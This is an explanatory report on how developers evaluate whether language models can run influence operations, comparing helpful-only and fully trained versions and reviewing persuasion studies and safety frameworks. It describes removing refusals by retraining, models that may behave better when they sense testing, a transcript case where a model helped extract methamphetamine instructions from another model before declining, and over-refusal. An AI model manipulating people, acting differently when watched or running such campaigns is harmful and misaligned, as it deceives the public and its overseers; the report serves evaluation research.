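# Testing whether language models can run influence operations: helpful-only and fully trained versions compared

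## Influence operations, uplift and the two versions of a model

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or political outcomes by deceptive means, such as fake accounts or fabricated content. Governments, politicians and firms for hire have run them, and researchers and social media companies have documented hundreds over the past decade or so. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write most of the text that an operation needs. Once a developer connects them to software tools, they can also post on a platform, read the replies and decide what to post next. AI developers have therefore begun testing models before release to see whether they can run a whole operation by themselves. The developers run these tests on simulated social media with two versions of the same model. They use a version with little or no training to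 refuse harmful requests to gauge what the model can do, and the version meant for customers to gauge whether it refuses.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience's views. Under this definition, the message can be true and anyone can spread it. A true story repeated by five hundred invented citizens would count, but an openly signed editorial would not, however one-sided. The operators do not have to be foreign. In 2021, for example, Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government that had used false copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists.

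People often use terms such as "disinformation", "information operations" and "malinformation" interchangeably, as Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) note in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*. "Disinformation campaign", a term common in the older literature on language models, usually means the narrower case in which the operators knowingly spread false or misleading information.

### The stages of an operation

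Researchers divide influence operations into stages in different ways, but the parts are much the same. An operation starts with an aim. Operators may want to persuade people, to move those who already agree to act, or to distract an audience from a story that is going badly for the operators. The aim affects every later stage. For example, Goldstein and colleagues note that the quality of each message matters much less when the aim is to distract.

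Next the operators study which groups the audience contains, what they already believe and where they talk to each other. They also create personas, the invented identities behind fake accounts. A believable persona needs an email address or phone number, a profile picture, a history and some consistency over time. Most models of an operation put the study of the audience first, but Nimmo and Hutchins, who built theirs on the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle, start with the accounts. They argue that anyone who wants to look around on social media probably needs an account.

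An operation also needs content, which ranges from short posts to long articles, memes and video, and it needs people to see that content. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, describes bots and platform algorithms that amplify the material, followed by sustained engagement with real users who do not know whom they are arguing with. Astroturfing is the usual word for using personas to pass a campaign off as spontaneous public opinion. Throughout a campaign, operators face platform friction, which consists of bans, limits on how often an account may post, and content moderation. They adapt by looking at what worked, replacing the accounts they lost and changing the message.

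Writing a good post is only one item on this list, and an operation can fail at nearly any of the others. Nimmo and Hutchins cite the Chinese network known as Spamouflage, which sometimes added popular hashtags to its posts to attract attention and typically got no engagement from anyone outside the network. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated platform to trace the steps between a post and its effect. A post can affect a simulated civilian only if the civilian encounters it and a language model acting as judge finds it relevant to the belief in question. A fixed formula may then move the civilian's opinion. In one set of runs, with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operator accounts, about a third or less of the encounters that went through this procedure moved an opinion. In another set, with a different message, the share was 90%. The researchers wrote the formula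 themselves, so neither number is an estimate of how real people respond. But the gap between them is a reason not to treat a campaign's volume as a measure of its effect.

Goldstein and colleagues name three limits on existing influence campaigns: resources, message quality, and how easily others detect the operation. A language model plainly helps with quality. It also helps campaigns avoid detection in one respect, since investigators often catch them by their copied and pasted text and a model can word every post differently. A model saves resources by replacing paid writers, but fluent prose does not by itself supply accounts that survive a week of moderation. A model that can use tools might differ there from one that can only write, so a test of writing alone leaves open whether a model can run an influence operation.

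### Uplift is a comparison

The help a model gives a propagandist should be judged by its uplift, which is how much more the propagandist can achieve with the model than with the other tools available.

Definitions of uplift differ in their baseline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and breaks it down into speed, scale and depth. That works well for an investigator looking back at a case. For a developer deciding about one new model, a baseline of no AI would overstate the uplift, because the actor can already use older models and freely downloadable ones. The developer needs to know how much the new model adds to what those already make possible.

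Uplift also depends on the actor, even when the model and the text it produces are the same. The Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 election relied on hundreds of people. An organisation like that already has writers, so a model would mostly save it wages. A small group that barely speaks its target's language stands to gain far more. Investigators have spotted fake accounts by a misused idiom, or by a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe, and language models rarely make either mistake.

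A test score therefore does not measure uplift. If a model completes half of the steps in a simulated campaign, the uplift depends on how many of those steps the actor would have completed with last year's model or a few hired workers. Comparing the campaign with no campaign at all does not answer this either. The IO Factory researchers, for instance, subtract the opinion change in a matched run without any operators, which isolates the campaign's effect within their simulation. Uplift has to be measured against the campaign that the actor would have run without the model.

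### How one model comes to have two versions

Developers train a language model in steps. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safety.) After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, including propaganda, but it does not consistently follow or refuse users' requests.

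Next, the developer trains the model to be helpful, using examples and feedback to teach it to follow instructions, answer questions and complete tasks. Harmlessness training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers can mix these steps, so they are less distinct than this description suggests. Anthropic describes everything after pretraining in one sentence, as post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in its "constitution", a published document on how its models should behave.

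The fully trained model has had harmlessness training. The helpful-only version has been trained to follow instructions, with little or no training to refuse, because the developer either left that training out or later reversed it. An early section of the Mythos Preview card describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, while the section on influence campaigns describes it as having "reduced harmlessness training". The second description is more careful, and the difference matters because if any reluctance remains, it will lower a score that is meant to measure ability.

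Harmlessness training is only one of the protections around a released model. Safeguards in the broad sense also include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), classifiers (separate programs that flag suspicious use), human monitoring, and bans on offending accounts. A user who talks the model out of a refusal may still run into these.

### Can it, and will it?

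The two main questions are whether a model can run an influence operation and whether it will do so when someone asks. Developers measure the first, its capability, on the helpful-only version. They use the fully trained model to measure its willingness, meaning whether it complies or refuses.

| | The model refuses when asked | The model complies when asked |
|---|---|---|
| **It can run an operation** | The risk depends on how well the refusals and the other safeguards hold up against people who try to get past them. | The risk is at its highest. Anyone with access can order a campaign, and only monitoring and bans stand in the way. |
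| **It cannot run an operation** | The risk is low for now. Better tools or a more capable successor could change that. | A whole campaign would fail, but the model may still help with parts of one. A more capable successor with the same training would be dangerous. |

Both questions are needed because a refusal hides capability. If the fully trained model declines at the first message, the developer doesn't learn what it could have done next. The transcript would be the same whether the model could have kept the campaign going for a month or would have lost every account by the second day.

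Whether a model could run an influence operation if it didn't refuse matters because refusals can fail. A user may find a wording that gets around them, or somebody may steal the weights and retrain the model. Goldstein and colleagues list theft as one way propagandists might get a model. A developer can tolerate an imperfect refusal rate if it knows its model is incapable of running such an operation, but if the model is capable, each percentage point of failed refusals is worth worrying about.

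Neither answer is a simple yes or no. A model may write well and judge its audience well but be unable to keep twenty personas consistent. It may refuse a blunt request but do the same work when it is split into small pieces. Capability scores come out too low when testers put too little work into elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Refusal scores may mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, which might lead it to behave better than it would with a real user. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect refusal score while being useless to an honest campaign volunteer, so testers also count over-refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests.

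### From single texts to whole campaigns

Early tests measured only capability, and only with text. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which wrote more fluently than earlier models, and gave researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) access to study it. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021) reported how GPT-3 performed on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human involvement. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a new slant, and it easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. For the persuasion test, people selected the best of its short messages. After survey respondents read five of them, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

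The result was striking, but the researchers showed the messages directly to respondents, whereas a real operation would first have had to find an audience and hold its attention. This limitation also matters for all later work. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in an operation but could help them write far more. The researchers wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". The IRA, or Internet Research Agency, was a Russian organisation whose staff had posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. The researchers also advised defenders to target infrastructure such as fake accounts, because tracing the authorship of the text would be so hard. The model's willingness to help was not a factor, because the GPT-3 of that time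 had only been pretrained. The main barrier to misuse was OpenAI's tight control over who could use it.

Testers first checked the effect of harmlessness training one message at a time. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a current test with 300 harmful election-related requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. But someone planning an operation can spread requests over several messages. Anthropic also runs simulated conversations over many turns, which follow the step-by-step tactics of people who run influence operations. In these, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. A near-perfect score on single requests therefore does not guarantee the same result over a longer exchange, although the two tests use different material, so the gap does not isolate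 the effect of conversation length.

Even when a model helps through a long conversation, a human still has to do the posting. In April 2026 Anthropic reported its first tests of whether models could plan and run a campaign from start to finish without human prompting. It gave the model an agentic harness, software that lets a model act in a loop with tools, and the tools were those of a simulated social media platform. Anthropic has since updated the test and used it on later models. In July 2026 it reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 stayed well below what an autonomous operation would require, and that the fully trained version continued to refuse.

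The April results for Claude Mythos Preview include a scenario in which a hypothetical user orders an astroturfing campaign to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. The helpful-only version met an average of 59.5% of the scenario's success criteria, a measure called the task completion rate. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps of an operation. The fully trained version scored near 0% because it generally refused the task from the start.

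## Deciding what capability would matter

Before developers can test whether a model is dangerous in an influence operation, they have to decide what would count as dangerous. This means choosing an actor who might use the model, a baseline (the tools that actor would use otherwise), and how much extra help would be too much. Developers have made these choices in some detail for biological weapons and cyberattacks but have been much vaguer about influence operations, so the other two fields are a useful place to start.

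OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering for a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

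A threshold for influence operations could take the same form. For instance, a developer might worry once a model lets three people who barely speak the target's language keep up a campaign that would otherwise take a staff of thirty. These numbers are invented, but a threshold has to be about this specific before anyone can test for it. A developer worried about state agencies, which already have fluent writers, would need a different threshold, perhaps based on how many countries one agency could target at once.

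The baseline is hard to choose. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, which overstates what any single new model adds. But comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual increase. If each new model let the same small group run a campaign 10% larger than the previous model did, no single release would look alarming, yet after ten releases the campaign would be about 2.6 times its original size.

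Google uses both baselines at different points. It assesses a model's capabilities by comparison with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached a dangerous level, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, Google treats the added risk from its own release as probably low. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

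### Three things a test could measure

Testers also have to decide what to measure, such as how persuasive a model's text is, how much work or money the model saves, or whether it can run a campaign without people.

Persuasiveness is the easiest of these to study properly, because researchers can show text to real people and ask what they think before and after. The result provides little evidence about whether a propagandist could get anyone to read the text, or keep the accounts that post it from being shut down.

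The labour a model saves is closer to what a propagandist would care about. Ten thousand conversations of fourteen minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work, while a model can hold many of them at once. A tester could count the hours a team needs with and without the model. But those savings matter only if the operation was limited by a shortage of labour rather than, for example, a lack of readers.

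A test of whether a model can run a campaign without people, such as Anthropic's simulated campaign, covers work that the other measures leave out, like maintaining accounts and changing course when a message fails. But full autonomy is a strict standard. A model that needed one person for an hour a day would fail, even though it had replaced nearly the whole staff. Completing every step also doesn't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind, unless the simulated audience responds much as real people would.

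A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The best evidence from real people is on persuasion, because researchers can study it without running a deceptive campaign on the public.

### How persuasive models are in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a person or a model, without telling them which. The conversations typically lasted fourteen minutes, and participants rated their agreement again at the end. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

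The models were already on the market and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and no group of humans moved opinions nearly as much.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Points moved, compared with the control chat | Lead of the models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
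| 87 selected members of the public | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the models that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment. Their lead over the debaters before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

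The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and machine groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

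Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that participants were barely able to tell when their partner was making things up. The ability to persuade people with false claims is more useful than eloquence to someone running an influence operation, who may not care about accuracy.

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give part or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The model therefore changed people's behavior as well as their survey answers, although only £1 was at stake for each person.

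Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their views again. Among the conversations the researchers could follow up, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations.

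Persuasion by facts and reasons is legal, ordinary and often welcome, so a high score on a persuasion test doesn't by itself show a capacity for harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate manipulation from other persuasion. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by frightening people or inventing a deadline. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements.

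About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Afterwards the researchers measured changes of view and offered participants something to do about them, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The petitions and the organisations behind them were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

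On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference in donations. The model had its largest effects on investments and its smallest on health. In one health comparison, the model not instructed to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards.

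In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when not, yet it was about equally effective either way. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Even so, a developer who only counted manipulative phrases in a model's output would get a poor estimate of how well it manipulates people.

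Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests only British participants, as Hackenburg and colleagues largely did using British policy questions, should be cautious about applying the results to elections elsewhere.

### From a conversation to a campaign

Both experiments are good evidence that models can persuade people who talk to them. But the researchers recruited and paid the participants, so, as in the earlier GPT-3 survey, nobody had to find an audience first.

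The average change of opinion across a target audience is the share of people the campaign reaches, times the share of those people who stay for a conversation, times the average change per conversation. If a campaign reaches a tenth of an audience and a tenth of those people stay, only 1% of the audience has the conversation. The immediate effect in the follow-up sample was 12.9 points per conversation, which would shift the average across the whole audience by about 0.13 points. After several months the effect was 1.9 points per conversation, which would leave an average shift of about 0.02 points.

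The shares are invented, but the product also lets us compare the effect of using a model with the effect of getting more people to stay. If skilled people held the same conversations, the immediate average shift would be about 0.07 points, so replacing them with a model adds roughly 0.06. Getting twice as many people to stay would add 0.13. Labour saved matters because a model can also hold far more conversations than a human team, but it can hold them only with people who answer.

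The product assumes that everyone who stays is as open to persuasion as a paid volunteer. It also ignores posts that people read without replying, which make up much of a typical operation. Neither experiment measured how persuasive a model would be in that setting.

A more direct test would give some teams a model and leave others with the tools they already have. Each team would build a campaign with the same aim, and the researchers would compare the campaigns' effects on an audience. The difference would be the model's uplift on the outcome that concerns a developer. Hackenburg and colleagues did not run this kind of test, because their models argued directly with participants. Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess models as tools for producing content for influence campaigns.

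Such a trial would be difficult to run. Teams differ so much in skill that researchers would need many of them to detect the model's effect. They also couldn't ethically run deceptive campaigns on the public, so they would have to use volunteers on a closed platform or simulate the audience. Either choice brings back doubts about whether real people would have paid attention.

### What regulators and developers have adopted

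Regulators and developers now have written policies on manipulation by AI. Most of these policies cover the effect on a person's beliefs or behaviour, and few cover running an influence campaign.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can manage the most serious risks under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it must always assess four risks, as CSET explains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must judge how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it is not.

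Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that both the AI Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The researchers argue that a test before release should also look at the tactics a model uses, because an attempt to manipulate can harm a person even if it fails to change their mind. They add that the tactics might predict how successfully a model would manipulate people after release, although their own results on this were mixed.

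Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1, from April 2026. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory and gives no numerical threshold for it.

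Google's definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it suits a chatbot or a persona that argues with people. It is harder to apply to a model that runs two hundred accounts to push a hashtag, because most of the audience would never exchange messages with it. Google also tracks a lower level of danger for some risks, including biological weapons, but it has not set one for manipulation, so a model that made campaigns moderately cheaper might never come under the framework.

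The company nevertheless used the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe to produce the manipulation results in the published report on Gemini 3 Pro. Those results concern manipulation by the model in a conversation, so they don't show whether it could run an influence operation.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. An earlier version had listed it as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it mainly because it believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for showing where content came from, and that the risks from persuasion don't meet the criteria for its framework, which covers only severe harm.

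OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stolen election would be hard to measure in casualties or dollars. The company also requires that a risk be plausible, measurable and new, and that its harm be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails, beyond pointing to its definition of severe harm.

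The other criteria are less clear-cut. Influence operations are old, but OpenAI counts a harm as new if a particular actor could not previously have caused it at the same scale or cost. A campaign that once took hundreds of people and now takes three might qualify. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues found that most changes of opinion fade, but an election result usually stands even if voters later change their minds. The strongest objection may be about measurement, because a persuasion score is easy to produce but nobody can yet convert it into an amount of political harm.

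Outside the framework, OpenAI still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. It says it also continues to study how persuasive its models are. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the capabilities it marks for further research. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

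That objection has some force. OpenAI created its research categories for dangers that it cannot yet measure or that don't yet meet all its criteria. One category covers models that carry out long tasks without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. But it covers them only as a route to a harm that OpenAI still tracks, such as a cyberattack, so an autonomous influence operation would not count.

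OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the highest level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework by then, so persuasion's place in it could change again.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to security and release measures. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with cyberattacks and several other risks. The company says it published this framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they assess and manage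 catastrophic risks. It has not published a pass mark for its simulated campaign.

### How severe the risk could be

These differences between the companies reflect a real disagreement about how much harm a better influence operation could do.

The first reason to treat this capability as severe is that persuading people one at a time no longer requires a skilled person for each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could flow to whoever has the most capable models, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions the models will argue for. Even a small, temporary effect could matter in a close election. A campaign that changes a vote in its final week has succeeded even if the voter later regrets it, so the fading that the researchers measured over five to ten months is less reassuring than it first appears.

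Audiences may not provide much protection. Participants in those experiments were poor at spotting false claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

The opposing case is that propagandists have never been short of content. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found the largest advantage for AI, also give some of the best reasons to doubt that it would carry over to a whole population. They point out that content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. People have little attention to spare and hold on to their existing views. Platforms can demand proof of identity before someone opens an account. And outside a paid study, few people will spend fourteen minutes discussing policy with an unknown account.

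Google's policy takes a middle position, recommending only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches its manipulation level. Google reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. That seems reasonable for a slow shift in public opinion, but it is less convincing for a false story released two days before a vote, when there may be no time to respond.

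For now, the sceptics have the better evidence on distribution, but their argument depends on distribution remaining difficult. A model that can create personas, learn which groups respond and replace the accounts it loses might make it easier. More persuasion experiments wouldn't show whether it can. A developer would have to test the model with accounts and an audience.

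## Preparing a helpful-only version of the model

A finished model that refuses a simulated campaign at the start scores close to zero, however capable it is.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how misleading such a zero can be. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company planned to let anyone download. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the model further, both to stop it refusing and to improve its biology, it scored higher than the experts. Some of that increase was new skill, but the original zero did not measure how much the model already knew.

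A helpful-only version is meant to remove the refusals and leave everything else unchanged. Testers need one only for tasks that the finished model refuses. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused their cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model they used for comparison, refused 0.7% of the time, so they tested the ordinary version of o3 on those tasks. By contrast, the finished Claude models refuse nearly all of the simulated influence campaign, so everything Anthropic knows about their ability to run one comes from helpful-only versions.

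### Where helpful-only models came from

The idea goes back to Anthropic's early research on training assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It also noted that being helpful to the user conflicts with being harmless to others when the user wants help with something harmful.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured that conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid people to talk to language models and choose between two replies at each step. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so the researchers knew what to train against.

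The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which score each reply. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the estimated probability that a person would prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The researchers then trained the assistant to write high-scoring replies, using the score as its reward.

A preference model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance (50%) on the other kind, so it was systematically choosing the wrong reply. This happened because the two kinds of choice can favor opposite replies. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the reply with the best plan is both the most helpful and the most harmful. Preference models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data learned to handle both.

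The trade-off also appeared in the assistants. Earlier in the project, many of them gave exaggerated answers to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by flatly refusing harmful requests, and to learn this it only has to recognise them, whereas giving useful answers takes much more skill. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

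For comparison, the researchers also trained assistants on the helpfulness data alone, and these were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, started with purely helpful assistants, which the researchers then trained to be harmless. Helpful-only models were therefore a by-product of harmlessness research before developers used them to measure dangerous abilities.

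### Three ways to make one

A developer can leave out harmlessness training, use an earlier snapshot of the model, or train the finished model further.

Bai and colleagues made a helpful-only model by leaving out harmlessness training. In principle, such a model has never learned to refuse, though it may have picked up some reluctance from its pretraining text. This approach is expensive because modern post-training is long and teaches skills such as tool use along with good behaviour. To get a helpful-only version with the same skills as the fully trained model, the developer would have to repeat much of that training without the harmlessness part.

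A snapshot is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the developer saved one before harmlessness training began, it takes no extra work to make, but it lacks whatever the model learned afterwards. Testers may also use an earlier snapshot to save time. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slowest biological studies on a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. In one study, biologists each had 16 hours of work over three days. Anthropic compared the snapshot with the released model on automated tests and judged their risk-relevant abilities to be similar.

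Training the finished model further keeps its latest skills, but could damage some of them or leave some of its reluctance in place. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Anthropic has not published its method for making helpful-only models in detail, but its wording suggests that it usually trains refusals in and then removes them. The Mythos Preview card, for example, refers to safeguards "trained away". The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes making several helpful-only snapshots of each model by removing safeguards and harmlessness training. Anthropic tested these along with ordinary snapshots and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. To be cautious, it gave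 its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot.

Because of that variation, two helpful-only versions of the same model might score differently on the campaign test, and one might lack an ability that the other has. For its automated chemical and biological tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the highest score of any snapshot. It does not say that it did this for the influence campaigns, where it reports an average over runs of what appears to be a single helpful-only version.

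### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most detailed public account of what happens when a developer deliberately makes its finished model more dangerous. OpenAI did this because, once it released the weights, anyone could retrain the model, and the company could not monitor them or take the model back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing an open model should include the changes that a malicious user could feasibly make. Developers of earlier open models had typically reported how often the released version refused requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

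The researchers made one version that no longer refused requests and others that also had training in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On separate tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training slightly raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field, which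 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

In the study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and browsing hardly helped. The remaining failures there were mostly general ones, such as misjudging time limits, having trouble with tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working. Other ways of drawing out ability, such as having the model choose between several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

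If influence campaigns work the same way, a helpful-only version with good tools would already show most of what a well-funded attacker could get. The evidence for this is indirect because the study did not test influence operations. It took its topics from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had dropped persuasion four months earlier. The researchers also warn that they may have underestimated the model's full ability in the two fields they did test, because their training data was limited and their agentic harness was simple.

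### No safeguards or reduced training

OpenAI reports a refusal rate for its helpful-only version. Anthropic describes its own less clearly. The Mythos Preview card describes it as having no safeguards in one place and "reduced harmlessness training" in another. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 repeats both descriptions.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic might have switched off the classifiers and other external protections while leaving some trained reluctance in the weights. It may also have made more than one version, since the Mythos Preview card mentions a helpful-only variant "without harmlessness training" for a different test. But the two descriptions lead to different interpretations of the score.

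Suppose a helpful-only version could meet 70% of a scenario's success criteria if it tried, but leftover reluctance makes it fail 15% of those. It would score 59.5%, the score Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in the voter scenario. The 70% and 15% are invented, and nothing in the card suggests that this happened. A less capable version with no reluctance could get the same score, but the two models would present different risks, because anyone who removed the remaining reluctance from the first would have a tool that met 70% of the criteria.

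Leftover reluctance also complicates comparisons between models. In the same scenario, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 scored about five points lower than Mythos Preview's. A small difference in how much reluctance Anthropic removed from each model could account for some of the gap. The simplest remedy would be to publish how often each helpful-only version declined or abandoned a step, which Anthropic has not done for the campaign test.

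### How the preparation can go wrong

Outright refusals are the easiest problem to find because the model states them in writing, but they don't always come at the start. In a separate review of Mythos Preview transcripts, Anthropic found five in which the finished model worked on getting another model to give instructions for making methamphetamine, submitted a good answer, and only then declined on ethical grounds. Refusing did not lower its score because it had already submitted the answer. But if a model refused in the second week of a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, the test would lose everything after that point.

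Reluctance is harder to detect when the model complies but holds back, for example by writing milder messages than the operator wanted or creating fewer accounts. A tester could look for this by checking which criteria the model misses. If it succeeds at difficult but innocent steps, such as analysing which posts did well, and fails at easy but objectionable ones, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

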